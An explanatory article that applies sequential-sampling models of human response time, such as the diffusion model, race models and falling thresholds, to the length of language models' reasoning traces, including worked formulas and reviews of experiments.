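# Evidence-accumulation models of response time applied to how long language models reason before answering

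## Response times in psychology and reasoning length in language models

Sequential sampling models, or evidence-accumulation models, are mathematical accounts of how people and animals make quick choices. They treat a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which drifts up and down until it reaches a threshold and the person answers. The same process therefore accounts for both which answer the person gives and how long it takes. Psychologists have worked with these models since the 1960s, mostly on decisions that take about a second.

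Many large language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and they tend to write more, and so take longer, when the problem is harder. Several research groups have compared the length of this reasoning with human response times. If the two vary for similar reasons, a theory that explains why people hesitate might also explain why a language model reasons at length about one question and briefly about another.

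### The dot-motion experiment

Psychologists time their subjects because accuracy alone is ambiguous. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis et al., 2018) gives the example of two men, aged 73 and 22, who press a button to say whether a string of letters is a word. The younger man is much quicker, but the older man makes slightly fewer mistakes. The younger man may be better at the task, or the older man may be more careful or have slower fingers. Comparing their average response times and accuracy separately is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

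The same researchers ran a standard experiment in the field. Twenty psychology students in Basel watched a cloud of 120 dots and pressed one of two mouse buttons to report whether it was moving left or right. On easy trials 20% of the dots moved together in one direction, on hard trials 10%, and the rest jumped about at random. No single dot travelled far enough to reveal the answer. Easy and hard trials came in random order, so the students could not prepare for either. In some blocks of trials the students were told to be accurate and saw a message after every error, and in others they were told to be fast and saw a message whenever they took longer than 0.8 seconds.

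| Instruction | Difficulty | Correct answers | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | Easy | 95% | 0.63 s |
| Be accurate | Hard | 86% | 0.75 s |
| Be fast | Easy | 85% | 0.49 s |
| Be fast | Hard | 75% | 0.52 s |

The students were slower and less accurate on hard trials than on easy ones, whichever instruction they were given. They also made more errors on the same kind of display when they hurried. Both findings are very consistent. The second also appears in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, where 32 people did a similar dot task at one fixed difficulty, and the instruction to be fast cut their mean time from 832 to 650 milliseconds and their accuracy from 78.8% to 76.2%.

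Accuracy was almost the same on easy trials under time pressure (85%) and hard trials without it (86%), so only the response times (0.49 and 0.75 seconds) distinguish the two conditions. A sequential sampling model accounts for the difference with two quantities, the drift rate and the threshold. The drift rate is the average speed and direction in which evidence builds up, and it is lower when fewer dots move together. A low drift rate slows responses and gives noise more chance to carry the total to the wrong threshold. The threshold is the amount of evidence at which the person stops. Lowering it makes responses faster but less accurate, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The models add a third quantity, non-decision time, for everything other than deciding, such as taking in the display and pressing the button.

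In the Basel data, difficulty slowed the students by 0.12 seconds when they were being careful but by only 0.03 seconds when they were hurrying. This is expected if hurrying lowers the threshold, because the speed at which evidence accumulates has less effect on response time when the total has a shorter way to go.

People also adjust their thresholds without being told to. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) gave four participants points for correct answers and asked them to earn as many points per minute as they could. Halfway through, the researchers began cancelling a small share of the trials that ran too long, without telling the participants. Response times fell by about a third on displays with no net motion and by about 9% on the clearest ones, and accuracy dropped slightly. The model that best explained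 the data had a threshold that fell during each trial, and fell faster once slow responses carried a greater penalty.

### From Wald's test to recordings in the brain

The mathematics comes from statistics. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945 is a rule for when to stop collecting data. An inspector who wants to know whether a batch of goods is defective tests one item at a time, updates the odds after each, and stops once the odds pass a limit that depends on how many mistakes are tolerable. This can take far fewer items than a sample of fixed size. Alan Turing developed the same idea independently, as Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, recounts, and psychologists soon tried it on people. In 1958 Becker showed participants cards with letters on them, for example P and Q, and let them see as many as they needed to judge whether the cards came from a source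 with twice as many Ps or with equal numbers. Their behaviour fitted Wald's predictions to a first approximation. Stone turned the test into a formal model of response times in 1960, the random walk, and Laming extended it later in the decade. One flaw of the early versions was that they predicted the same response times for right and wrong answers, whereas people's wrong answers often take longer, a pattern with the name of slow errors. Roger Ratcliff dealt with this in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from one trial to the next. His diffusion model, with one running total between two thresholds, is still the most popular of the family. (The diffusion language models in *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025), which produce text by refining it over repeated steps, are a different thing altogether.)

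Around 2000, the neuroscientists Shadlen and Newsome recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys during the dot task and found what looked like the running total itself. The average firing rate climbed while the monkey watched. As *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* describes, the rate climbed more steeply when the motion was stronger and reached a common level just before the monkey answered with an eye movement.

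Those climbing curves were averages over many trials, and other mechanisms can produce the same average. Sudden jumps that come at a different moment on each trial, for example, also average out to a smooth ramp. A second doubt arose because silencing the neurons had no effect on judgements of motion, according to *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*. Later work has answered much of this. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports that silencing does impair such decisions and that the animals then compensate, which may be why earlier experiments missed the impairment. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons at once, enough to follow one decision at a time. The signal on a single trial wandered, and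 the signals from different trials spread apart over time much as the theory predicts for running totals of noisy evidence. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, call this strong evidence, though they add that most of the neurons belonged to neither of the two groups that the theory describes. The case for accumulation in simple perceptual choices therefore now rests on neural recordings as well as behaviour.

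### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. If x is the question and s₁, s₂, s₃ are the successive pieces of the output, the probability of the whole is

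p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | x, s₁) · p(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) · …

*LATTS* (2025) writes the formula for whole reasoning steps, but it also holds for single tokens. Each step or token depends on the question and on everything already written. Each is also chosen partly by chance, so the same question can produce a long text on one run and a short one on another.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a reasoning trace, in which it works on the problem, before it writes the answer. A special end-of-thinking token separates the two. The model generates this token like any other, so at each point in the trace the token has some probability of coming next. Software can also insert it. In some of the experiments in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), the researchers let the trace run to a chosen number of tokens and then appended the end-of-thinking token, so the model had to answer from the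 reasoning it had written so far.

A model can use the trace to store intermediate results. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, demonstrate this with a task similar to Becker's, in which letters arrive one at a time and the model must report which of two target letters appeared more often. Without a trace, seven models did about as well as guessing, and the last few letters had far too much influence on their answers. With a trace, they did better at every sequence length, and all the letters influenced their answers nearly equally. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models typically went back over the letters, wrote out running counts, and used those counts in the final answer.

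*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that reasoning raised the output on one engineering task from several dozen tokens to a few thousand, and that response time was almost proportional to the number of tokens. Reasoning length, the number of tokens in the reasoning trace, is therefore an obvious candidate for a measure of response time in language models.

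Long traces came out of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from an ordinary language model. An attempt at a mathematics or programming problem earned 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*), with a further reward for keeping the reasoning between the proper markers (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). The model was given no examples of good reasoning. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts, its responses grew longer and its scores rose during training, and it began to reconsider its earlier text, often in passages that open with "wait" or "alternatively". Its traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used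 a longer training process for the released model. That process started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected outputs (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

Neither of R1-Zero's two rewards penalized long reasoning, so a correct answer after ten thousand tokens earned as much as one after a hundred. Kira's participants, by contrast, earned fewer points per minute when they took longer to answer. The human decision threshold is usually understood as a compromise between accuracy and speed, and it is not obvious that training like R1-Zero's would produce such a compromise.

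### The proposed correspondence

The comparison pairs four quantities from the psychology of choice with four from reasoning models. The effort setting in the third row lets a user ask the model to reason less or more.

| Sequential sampling model | Reasoning model | What the pairing would have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Reasoning length | One stopping rule explains both how long traces run and how often they end in a correct answer |
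| Drift rate | Ease of the problem | Easier problems bring shorter traces and fewer errors, even when the amount of material to work through is the same |
| Threshold | Effort setting | More effort brings longer traces and fewer errors on the same problem, and adds most length on hard problems |
| Choice | Final answer | The trace ends because one answer has gathered enough support, and the model gives that answer |

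Treating reasoning length as a response time is useful even without a theory of accumulation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, analyse the accuracy of language models together with the length of their traces, linking the two through a correlation between a model's underlying ability and speed. This gives more precise estimates of ability than accuracy alone, but the measurement method would work just as well if nothing in the trace were adding up towards a threshold. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) and others report that models write longer traces on the items that take people longer. This finding doesn't require accumulation either, because systems that differ internally can still divide their effort in similar ways if each has adapted to the task (*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*,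 2025). An accumulation account must go further and predict, from a few quantities, how often the model is right and how its trace lengths are distributed, including the long tail.

The letter-counting task is relevant to drift rate because Xue and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence separately from its amount. Strength was the lead of one letter over the other as a share of all target letters, the counterpart of the share of dots that move together. Traces got shorter as this share rose from 0.05 to 0.20, but they lengthened much more as the sequence grew from 20 letters to 60. This effect of sequence length fits poorly with the comparison to drift rate. If a model went back through the letters and stopped as soon as one of them was far enough ahead, then at a fixed strength it would stop at about the same place in a long sequence as in a short one, unless the short one ran out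 first. The result looks more like a full recount. However, the instructions told the models to count the letters, and a full recount is the correct way to do that, so a task that leaves the model free to stop early would be a better test.

For the threshold, the closest match to the Basel instructions is a set of prompts in *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025). The low-effort prompt states that the model has "extremely limited time to think" and should put speed first, while the high-effort prompt states that time is unlimited. Some models instead have a built-in effort setting. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared the low, medium and high settings of GPT-OSS, a pair of open models from OpenAI, with human response times in arithmetic, and concluded that the setting acts as a ceiling. A ceiling cuts off only the longest traces, whereas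 a higher threshold makes the model gather more evidence on every problem, so even easy problems should take somewhat longer and hard ones much longer, as in Basel.

In studies that Dutilh and colleagues review, instructing people to be careful raised the estimated threshold, as expected, but in some cases also changed the estimated non-decision time or drift rate. It would therefore be unfair to require that language models show a change in the threshold alone.

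The pairing of choice with final answer may be the hardest to justify, although it looks the most straightforward. In a sequential sampling model, stopping and choosing are a single event, because the process ends and the answer is fixed when the total reaches the threshold for an option such as "left". A reasoning model ends its thinking with a token that does not name an answer, and then generates the answer as further text. There is also not always a short list of options for evidence to favour, since a mathematics problem may have any number as its solution. For the pairing to hold, support for one answer would have to build up over the trace and trigger the end-of-thinking token when it is strong enough. Researchers can look for this by forced answering, which means cutting a trace at a chosen point and making the model answer at once. If the forced answer stops changing long before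 the trace ends, something other than a threshold on evidence is keeping the trace going. Checking may be one reason, since in one trace from the letter-counting study the model counted all the letters and then went through them again to check.

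## How diffusion and race models produce choices and times

A diffusion model predicts how often someone will answer correctly and how long the decision will take from three quantities: the drift rate, the threshold and the strength of the noise. Because the same quantities determine both accuracy and time, the model predicts several patterns that researchers can look for in language models as well as in people.

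### From a random walk to a diffusion

The random walk is a simpler version in which evidence arrives in separate pieces. Suppose a participant gets a series of brief glimpses of a cloud of dots moving left. Each glimpse suggests "left" with probability 0.6 and "right" with probability 0.4. The participant adds 1 to a running total for every "left", subtracts 1 for every "right", and answers when the total reaches +3 or −3. This takes about eight glimpses on average, and the answer is correct 77% of the time.

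If the glimpses become very short and very numerous, and each one moves the total only slightly, the random walk turns into a diffusion. Over a short interval dt, the total x changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

In this equation, v is the drift rate, s is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of dt. The total starts at 0. If it reaches +a first, the participant gives the correct answer, and if it reaches −a first, the wrong one. The response time is the time the total takes to reach +a or −a, plus the non-decision time.

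Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the two formulas that follow from this:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. When the evidence is strong compared with the noise, the mean time is therefore close to a/v, the time needed to cover a distance a at speed v. When the evidence is weak, the mean time is shorter than a/v because noise often carries the total to a threshold early. Doubling v, a and s together changes neither result, so the units of evidence are arbitrary and researchers fix one of the three. The examples here use s = 1.

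| Threshold a | Accuracy, v = 0.5 | Mean time, v = 0.5 | Accuracy, v = 1 | Mean time, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.43 | 99.8% | 2.99 |

At the lower drift rate, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points of accuracy and about 2.1 units of time. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds slightly more time than the first step but only 7 points of accuracy. At the higher drift rate, each step adds about half as much time.

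Decision times also vary widely even when the problem stays the same. With v = 0.5 and a = 2, their standard deviation is 2.3, not far below the mean of 3.05. Many decisions finish quickly, but a few take much longer to reach a threshold, so the distribution has the long right tail that psychologists find in human response times.

### In what sense the stopping rule is optimal

In the random walk, each glimpse of "left" multiplies the odds in favour of "left" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each glimpse of "right" divides them by 1.5. When the total reaches +3, the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, whether it took three glimpses or thirty-three. The running total is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the odds, and stopping at ±3 means stopping at a chosen level of certainty. This procedure is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, and Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure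 with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The total in the diffusion model is also proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so, as Bogacz and colleagues show, the diffusion model is optimal in the same sense.

For example, a participant who stops as soon as one direction leads by two glimpses is right 69.2% of the time and needs 3.85 glimpses on average. One who stops when either direction has three glimpses in its favour is right 68.3% of the time and needs 4.07. The lead rule is more accurate and needs fewer glimpses because it can stop at 2–0, when all the evidence favours one direction, and continues at 3–2, when the evidence is nearly balanced.

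Deciding at a fixed moment is even less efficient. If an experimenter demands an answer at time T, the participant does best by choosing whichever side the total is on. With v = 0.5, reaching 88% accuracy this way takes 5.6 units of time on every trial, against an average of 3.05 when the participant can stop at a threshold. A language model forced to answer after a certain number of tokens is in the same position as the interrupted participant, so its accuracy at that cutoff is not directly comparable with its accuracy on traces that ended there on their own.

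The proof guarantees the least time for a given accuracy, but the best accuracy to aim for depends on how much mistakes and delays matter. Suppose a participant with v = 0.5 wants as many correct answers as possible in a long session. With a pause of 2 time units between trials, thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 give about 25, 17 and 13 correct answers per 100 time units, so it is better to answer quickly. With a pause of 20 units, they give about 3.5, 3.8 and 3.7, so it is better to be more careful. Bogacz and colleagues proved that each such goal they considered has a single best threshold.

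For a fixed threshold to be optimal, the strength of the evidence must also be the same from one decision to the next, or the decision-maker must know it in advance, as Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*. Neither is likely for a reasoning model, which may get a sum and then a research problem without being told how hard each one is.

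### Slow errors and fast errors

The random walk shows why the basic model predicts equal times for correct and wrong answers. To reach +3 in five glimpses, a participant needs four that favour the correct answer and one against. To reach −3 in five, the participant needs the reverse. Each sequence that ends in the correct answer has a mirror image that ends in the wrong one, and the correct version is 1.5³ times as likely. With seven glimpses the split is five to two, but the ratio is still 1.5³. Correct answers therefore outnumber wrong ones by the same factor at every response time, so the two sets of times have the same distribution. In the diffusion model this factor is exp(2va/s²), which gives the accuracy formula above.

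In real data, errors can be slower or faster than correct answers. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) discusses an experiment by Ratcliff and Rouder in which three people each judged about 8,000 patches of pixels as bright or dark. When the instructions stressed accuracy, errors were slower than correct answers at all 33 levels of brightness. When the instructions stressed speed, errors were faster. For the easiest patches, one participant under time pressure averaged 0.331 seconds on the 40 correct answers and 0.265 seconds on the 4 errors.

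Ratcliff's variation in drift rate, which may reflect changes in attention, produces slow errors. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the drift rate v is 1 on half the trials and 0.25 on the other half. When v is 1, accuracy is 98% and the mean time is 1.93. When v is 0.25, accuracy is 73% and the mean time is 3.70. Within each half, correct and wrong answers take equally long. But about 94% of the errors come from the slower half, so when the trials are pooled, correct answers average 2.68 and wrong ones 3.59.

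The same mixture makes slower answers less accurate. Answers that arrive at time 1 are right about 90% of the time, and answers that arrive at time 6 only 77%, although the total has reached the same threshold in both cases. If a given amount of evidence took a long time to gather, the problem was probably hard, so the answer is less likely to be correct. Calder-Travis and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why people are less confident after slow decisions.

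Fast errors can come from variation in the starting point. A participant may expect "left" after a run of left-moving displays, or may begin to accumulate noise before the display appears, so the total starts closer to one threshold than the other. If v = 0.5 and a = 2, as before, and the total starts at +1 on half the trials and −1 on the other half, correct answers average 2.59 and wrong ones 1.86, because most errors come from trials that began near the wrong threshold. When people hurry and lower their thresholds, the same shift in starting point covers a larger part of the distance, which helps explain why errors become fast under time pressure. The counterpart in a language model would be a leaning towards one answer before it had written any reasoning.

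Modern applications usually include both kinds of variation, and let non-decision time vary as well. *Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors* (Dao, Gunawan and colleagues, 2023) describes the full diffusion model as having seven parameters: a mean and a spread for each of drift rate, starting point and non-decision time, and the distance between the thresholds. The model can produce slow errors, fast errors, or a change from one to the other. Because almost any result is compatible with some setting of the parameters, the relative speed of errors no longer tests the idea of accumulation itself.

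### When the drift points to the wrong answer

The formulas also work when the evidence favours the wrong answer on average, which makes v negative. With v = −0.5, the mean decision times are the same as before, but accuracy falls from 27% at a threshold of 1 to 12% at 2 and 5% at 3. This happens because correct answers now come only from noise, and a higher threshold averages out more of it.

A test usually contains some problems of each kind. If v is 0.5 on 80% of the problems and −0.5 on the rest, overall accuracy at the three thresholds is 64%, 73% and 77%, and it approaches but never exceeds 80% as the threshold rises further. Raising the threshold improves this average, which hides the falling accuracy on a fifth of the problems.

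Base-rate neglect may be a human case. In a well-known type of problem, someone picks a person at random from 995 lawyers and 5 engineers and describes the person as "nerdy". Many people conclude that the person is an engineer. The group sizes give odds of 199 to 1 in favour of a lawyer. If the word fits engineers ten times as often as lawyers, the description reduces those odds to about 20 to 1, so "lawyer" is still much the better answer. On the logarithmic scale, the group sizes contribute 5.3 towards "lawyer" and the description contributes 2.3 towards "engineer". Someone who gives the group sizes a tenth of their proper weight counts them as 0.53, and the evidence then accumulates towards "engineer".

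Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, built a diffusion model on this idea. They gave each of 151 participants 240 such problems, varying the group sizes and the strength of the stereotype independently. They used language models to measure how strongly each description suggested each group. The drift rate in their model is a weighted sum of the two sources of information. Of the participants, 54% relied mainly on the stereotype, 17% mainly on the group sizes, and 28% used both in a more balanced way.

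*Thinking in Vain* (2026), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that the fitted model predicts sharply diminishing gains in accuracy from greater caution. The model also predicts that people will spend the most time on problems where the stereotype and the underweighted group sizes nearly cancel out, which are not necessarily the problems where more thought would help. The paper also analyzes data from 2,428 people in other reasoning experiments and finds that, among those with a strong bias, thinking for longer did not lead them to correct substantially more errors.

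This result supports the weaker half of the prediction, that extra time brings little benefit, but it does not show that extra time made the biased participants less accurate. Accuracy should clearly decline only on problems where a person's own weighting favours the wrong answer, so a test for that decline would need to analyse those problems separately. Tests of language models need the same separation, because a modest average gain from longer reasoning could hide large gains on some problems and losses on others.

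### Race models

The diffusion model keeps a single total, so evidence for one answer counts against the other. A race model keeps a separate total, or accumulator, for each answer, and the first to reach its threshold decides the response. Heathcote and Matzke (2022), in *Winner takes all!*, compare the diffusion model to a tug of war and race models to a horse race.

The linear ballistic accumulator, which Brown and Heathcote introduced, is probably the easiest of these models to follow. Each accumulator begins at a random starting point k and rises in a straight line at a random rate d. If the threshold is b, it arrives after a time of

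(b − k)/d

The model has no noise during the decision. Once the starting points and rates are set, they determine the answer and the time, which is why the model is called "ballistic".

Suppose the accumulator for the correct answer starts at 2 and rises by 4 per unit of time, while the one for the wrong answer starts at 6 and rises by 1.6. With the threshold at 10, the correct accumulator wins because it needs 2 units of time and the wrong one needs 2.5. If the participant hurries and lowers the threshold to 7, the correct accumulator needs 1.25 units but the wrong one needs only 0.63, so its head start produces a fast error. Head starts matter little when the threshold is far above all the starting points. Errors then occur mainly on trials where the correct accumulator is unusually slow, and they take longer than correct answers because the wrong accumulator also tends to be slow.

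Brown and Heathcote fitted the model to five published experiments. It reproduced the switch from slow to fast errors in the brightness task with the same number of parameters as Ratcliff and Rouder's diffusion model. This makes it hard to infer from behaviour alone what happens during a decision, because the diffusion model attributes a large part of the variation to noise within the decision, while Brown and Heathcote's model has no such noise. *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* (Heathcote and Love, 2012) describes the central assumption of their model as being that differences between decisions outweigh fluctuations within them.

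Other models let the accumulators interact. In the leaky competing accumulator of Usher and McClelland (2001), each total gradually drains away and also suppresses its rival. In a simplified form, with inputs I₁ and I₂, leak λ and inhibition w, the two totals follow

dy₁ = (I₁ − λy₁ − wy₂) dt + noise

dy₂ = (I₂ − λy₂ − wy₁) dt + noise

Subtracting one line from the other gives the change in the lead:

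d(y₁ − y₂) = [(I₁ − I₂) + (w − λ)(y₁ − y₂)] dt + noise

If leak and inhibition are equal, the last term disappears and the lead drifts at a constant rate, as the total does in a diffusion model. Bogacz and colleagues show that the whole model then behaves almost like a diffusion, provided that both forces are strong, and that equal leak and inhibition also give the best performance. The simple race, with no interaction, cannot be reduced to a diffusion and is not optimal, because its stopping rule does not take into account how close the losing answer is.

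When leak and inhibition are out of balance, the order of the evidence matters. If the leak is stronger, old evidence fades, so the most recent evidence has too much influence. If inhibition is stronger, an early lead reinforces itself, so later evidence has too little influence. A leak would explain why the last few letters counted for too much when language models did the letter-counting task without a reasoning trace, although other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

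Race models are attractive for studying reasoning mainly because they allow more than two answers. The linear ballistic accumulator needs only one more accumulator for each extra option, and Brown and Heathcote applied it to a task with ten options. People's response times also grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, a regularity known as Hick's law. Heathcote and Matzke describe a version of the model by van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues that predicts this. It gives every ordered pair of options its own accumulator, so three options require six accumulators and ten require ninety. Each accumulator collects evidence for one option over the other, and an option wins only when it has beaten every rival.

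Some versions even allow answers on a continuous scale, such as a colour that the participant has to match. But all of these models assume that the set of possible answers is known when the decision begins. This suits a multiple-choice question, but a language model working on an open-ended mathematics problem may not come across the correct answer until late in its trace. A race model of that process would need rules for when a new accumulator can join and how much evidence it starts with.

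### Thresholds that fall with time

If the dots have no net motion, the drift rate is zero, and a participant with a fixed threshold of 2 takes 4 units of time on average to reach a decision that is no better than chance. About 3% of these decisions take more than 12 units. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* notes that such long times are both implausible and pointless, since the participant learns nothing by continuing to look. Thresholds that move closer together over time would bring every decision to an end.

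Calder-Travis and colleagues explain why lowering the threshold over time can be the best policy when difficulty varies and the decision-maker does not know it in advance. If the total is still near zero after a long time, the problem is probably very hard and further evidence will come too slowly to be worth the wait, so it is better to guess and move on. Participants in Kira's experiment behaved as if their thresholds fell in this way.

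Falling thresholds also produce slow errors, even if the drift rate doesn't vary. The odds that an answer is correct depend on the height of the threshold when the answer is given. If v = 0.5 and the threshold falls from 2 to 1, accuracy falls from 88% for the earliest answers to 73% for the latest. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) summarises a more general result that Fudenberg and colleagues proved in 2018: for a given drift rate, accuracy rises, falls or stays constant with response time if the threshold does the same. Slow errors in a language model would therefore not show whether the long traces came from harder problems or from a lower standard of evidence late in the trace.

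The evidence that people lower their thresholds is mixed. Calder-Travis and colleagues cite some studies that found falling thresholds in certain situations and others that did not. A rival explanation keeps the threshold fixed and adds a timer. Heathcote and Matzke describe a model by Hawkins and Heathcote in which two accumulators gather evidence for the two answers while a third measures time. If the timer finishes first, the participant guesses. If a reasoning model worked this way, some of its traces would end because they had grown long enough, regardless of the evidence gathered.

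### The dispute over whether the models can be wrong

Variable drift rates, variable starting points and moving thresholds let these models fit a wide range of data. In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) argued that no data could count against a sufficiently general form of them.

The reason is easiest to see in the linear ballistic accumulator. An accumulator that starts at zero and rises at rate d reaches the threshold b after a time of b/d, so setting d to b/t produces any decision time t. A researcher who may choose any distribution of rates can therefore reproduce any distribution of times, including one with three separate peaks. Brown and Heathcote avoid this by assuming that the rates follow a normal distribution, but they say they chose it because it was tractable and conventional. If the model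 can fail a test mainly because of this assumption, a failed test may show only that the rates are not normally distributed.

The proof requires that the distribution of rates be allowed to change when the instructions change from accuracy to speed, whereas researchers often assume that it stays the same. For the diffusion model, the proof also requires that the noise within a decision be allowed to be arbitrarily weak.

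*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) replied that the result was correct but unsurprising. A model whose parameters can have distributions of any shape will fit any data, which is why nobody had proposed one in more than half a century of work. The models psychologists use assume specific distributions, so they can fail to fit the data.

Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, answered by restoring the restrictions. He required the distribution of rates to have a single peak and to stay the same under different instructions, and in simulations based on real data he kept the noise as strong as in the original diffusion model. A model in which only the rates varied could still closely imitate one in which the starting point also varied. Many researchers had considered variation in the starting point essential for fitting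 human data, but this result suggests that response times and choices cannot establish whether it exists.

This seems to me a draw on the general question, with a clear loss for one particular use of the models.

 The restricted models can still fail, but a good fit is weak evidence for any single source of variation inside them.

The simplest diffusion models can still be tested directly. Echenique and colleagues describe a test that Fudenberg and colleagues published in 2020 for models with a single drift rate and a threshold that may change over time. The test uses accuracy at each response time to infer how high the threshold was at that moment, relative to the drift rate. The inferred thresholds imply a particular distribution of response times, and if the observed times do not match it, the model is wrong.

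For language models, this means that a close fit to a set of trace lengths is weak evidence by itself, since drift rates chosen freely for each problem could produce nearly any set of lengths. A more convincing test would be to estimate each problem's drift rate at one effort setting, then predict both accuracy and reasoning length at another setting by changing only the threshold. This test still assumes that the effort setting does not affect the drift rate, and instructions to hurry sometimes change it in people.

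## What can stand in for response time in a language model

In the Basel experiment, response time ran from the appearance of the dots to the mouse click. A language model's response time depends partly on the computers that run it, so researchers have looked for other measures. Most count the tokens in the reasoning trace, and some look at how many of the network's layers it takes to settle on each token.

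### Seconds

Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, timed six commercial systems on 1,766 multiple-choice questions from a review book on oral and maxillofacial surgery. They compared a fast system and a slower reasoning system from each of three companies and told all six to answer without explanations.

| Company | Fast system | Correct | Median time | Reasoning system | Correct | Median time |
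|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 81.4% | 0.2 s | o3 | 87.3% | 2.1 s |
| Microsoft | Copilot Quick | 77.9% | 0.2 s | Copilot Deep | 81.7% | 3.0 s |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.1% | 0.1 s | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 3.1 s |

The reasoning systems were about 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate and took at least ten times as long. They were also slower when they were wrong than when they were right. For example, o3's median time was 2.5 seconds for wrong answers and 2.0 seconds for right ones, which looks like the slow errors people make.

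The researchers sent the questions in batches of ten and recorded one time for each batch rather than one for each answer. The longest time for o3 was 15.5 seconds among both right and wrong answers, probably because one slow batch contained some of each. If the batches were random mixtures and each question was assigned a tenth of its batch's time, a real difference in time between wrong and right answers would shrink to a tenth of its size. If the hard questions were clustered together, some batches would be slow and have many errors, even if the wrong answers in them took no longer than the right ones. The study therefore shows that slower batches contained more mistakes, which is weaker evidence than finding that individual wrong answers took longer.

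It is also unclear what the response times measure. The researchers banned explanations so that the times would reflect reasoning speed rather than wordiness, but the reasoning systems still wrote traces of unknown length before answering. In three seconds, a system could write 300 tokens at 100 tokens per second, or 150 tokens at 50 tokens per second.

The speed at which a model generates text varies with server load, because a server usually computes the next tokens of many users' requests together. When the server is busy, a request may have to wait for a place and then runs more slowly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, therefore treats a latency figure as valid only for the workload that produced it. Some servers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. Predictable text then appears faster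 than surprising text, so the time per token changes within a trace. Hiding the summary of a model's reasoning also makes the answer start to arrive sooner, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, although the user still pays for all the reasoning.

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that Andrea Gregor de Varda, an MIT researcher who compared reasoning models with human volunteers, counted tokens because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the model's effort. A researcher can avoid most of these problems by running an open model on a private machine, one request at a time. But seconds are then nearly proportional to tokens, as in the engineering task mentioned earlier, so a token count gives almost the same information and is easier to get.

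### Tokens

A token count is a reasonable measure of computation because every token takes about the same amount of computation to produce. The model runs through all its layers for each token, whether the next one is "the" or the result of a difficult multiplication. Some models use only part of the network for each token, but that part has a fixed size. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. The computation per token does rise slowly as the trace gets longer, because the model has more earlier text to take into account.

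Each token therefore takes about the same amount of computation, whatever the language model is doing. A person can stop for ten seconds over one hard step, but a reasoning model can give that step more computation only by writing more tokens about it. It may well use 200 tokens to copy out an equation and five for the idea that solves the problem. In the diffusion model, every moment of a decision brings the same amount of evidence on average, so anyone who treats tokens as moments in that model has to assume that the important and unimportant ones even out over the trace.

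Each model also has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so the same text can have different token counts in different models. *OckBench* (2025) ran one model's complete outputs through several other models' tokenizers, and the totals differed by at most 10%, so the problem is small. Comparisons within a single model avoid it.

Differences in how a model happens to write are far larger. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows two attempts by GPT-OSS-120B at the same geometry problem. The correct one took 3,725 tokens. In the other, which took 27,724, the model set up its coordinates more than once, got stuck on an equation and finally guessed. Training also affects length, since a model trained with a length penalty, unlike R1-Zero, would presumably write shorter traces for the same problems.

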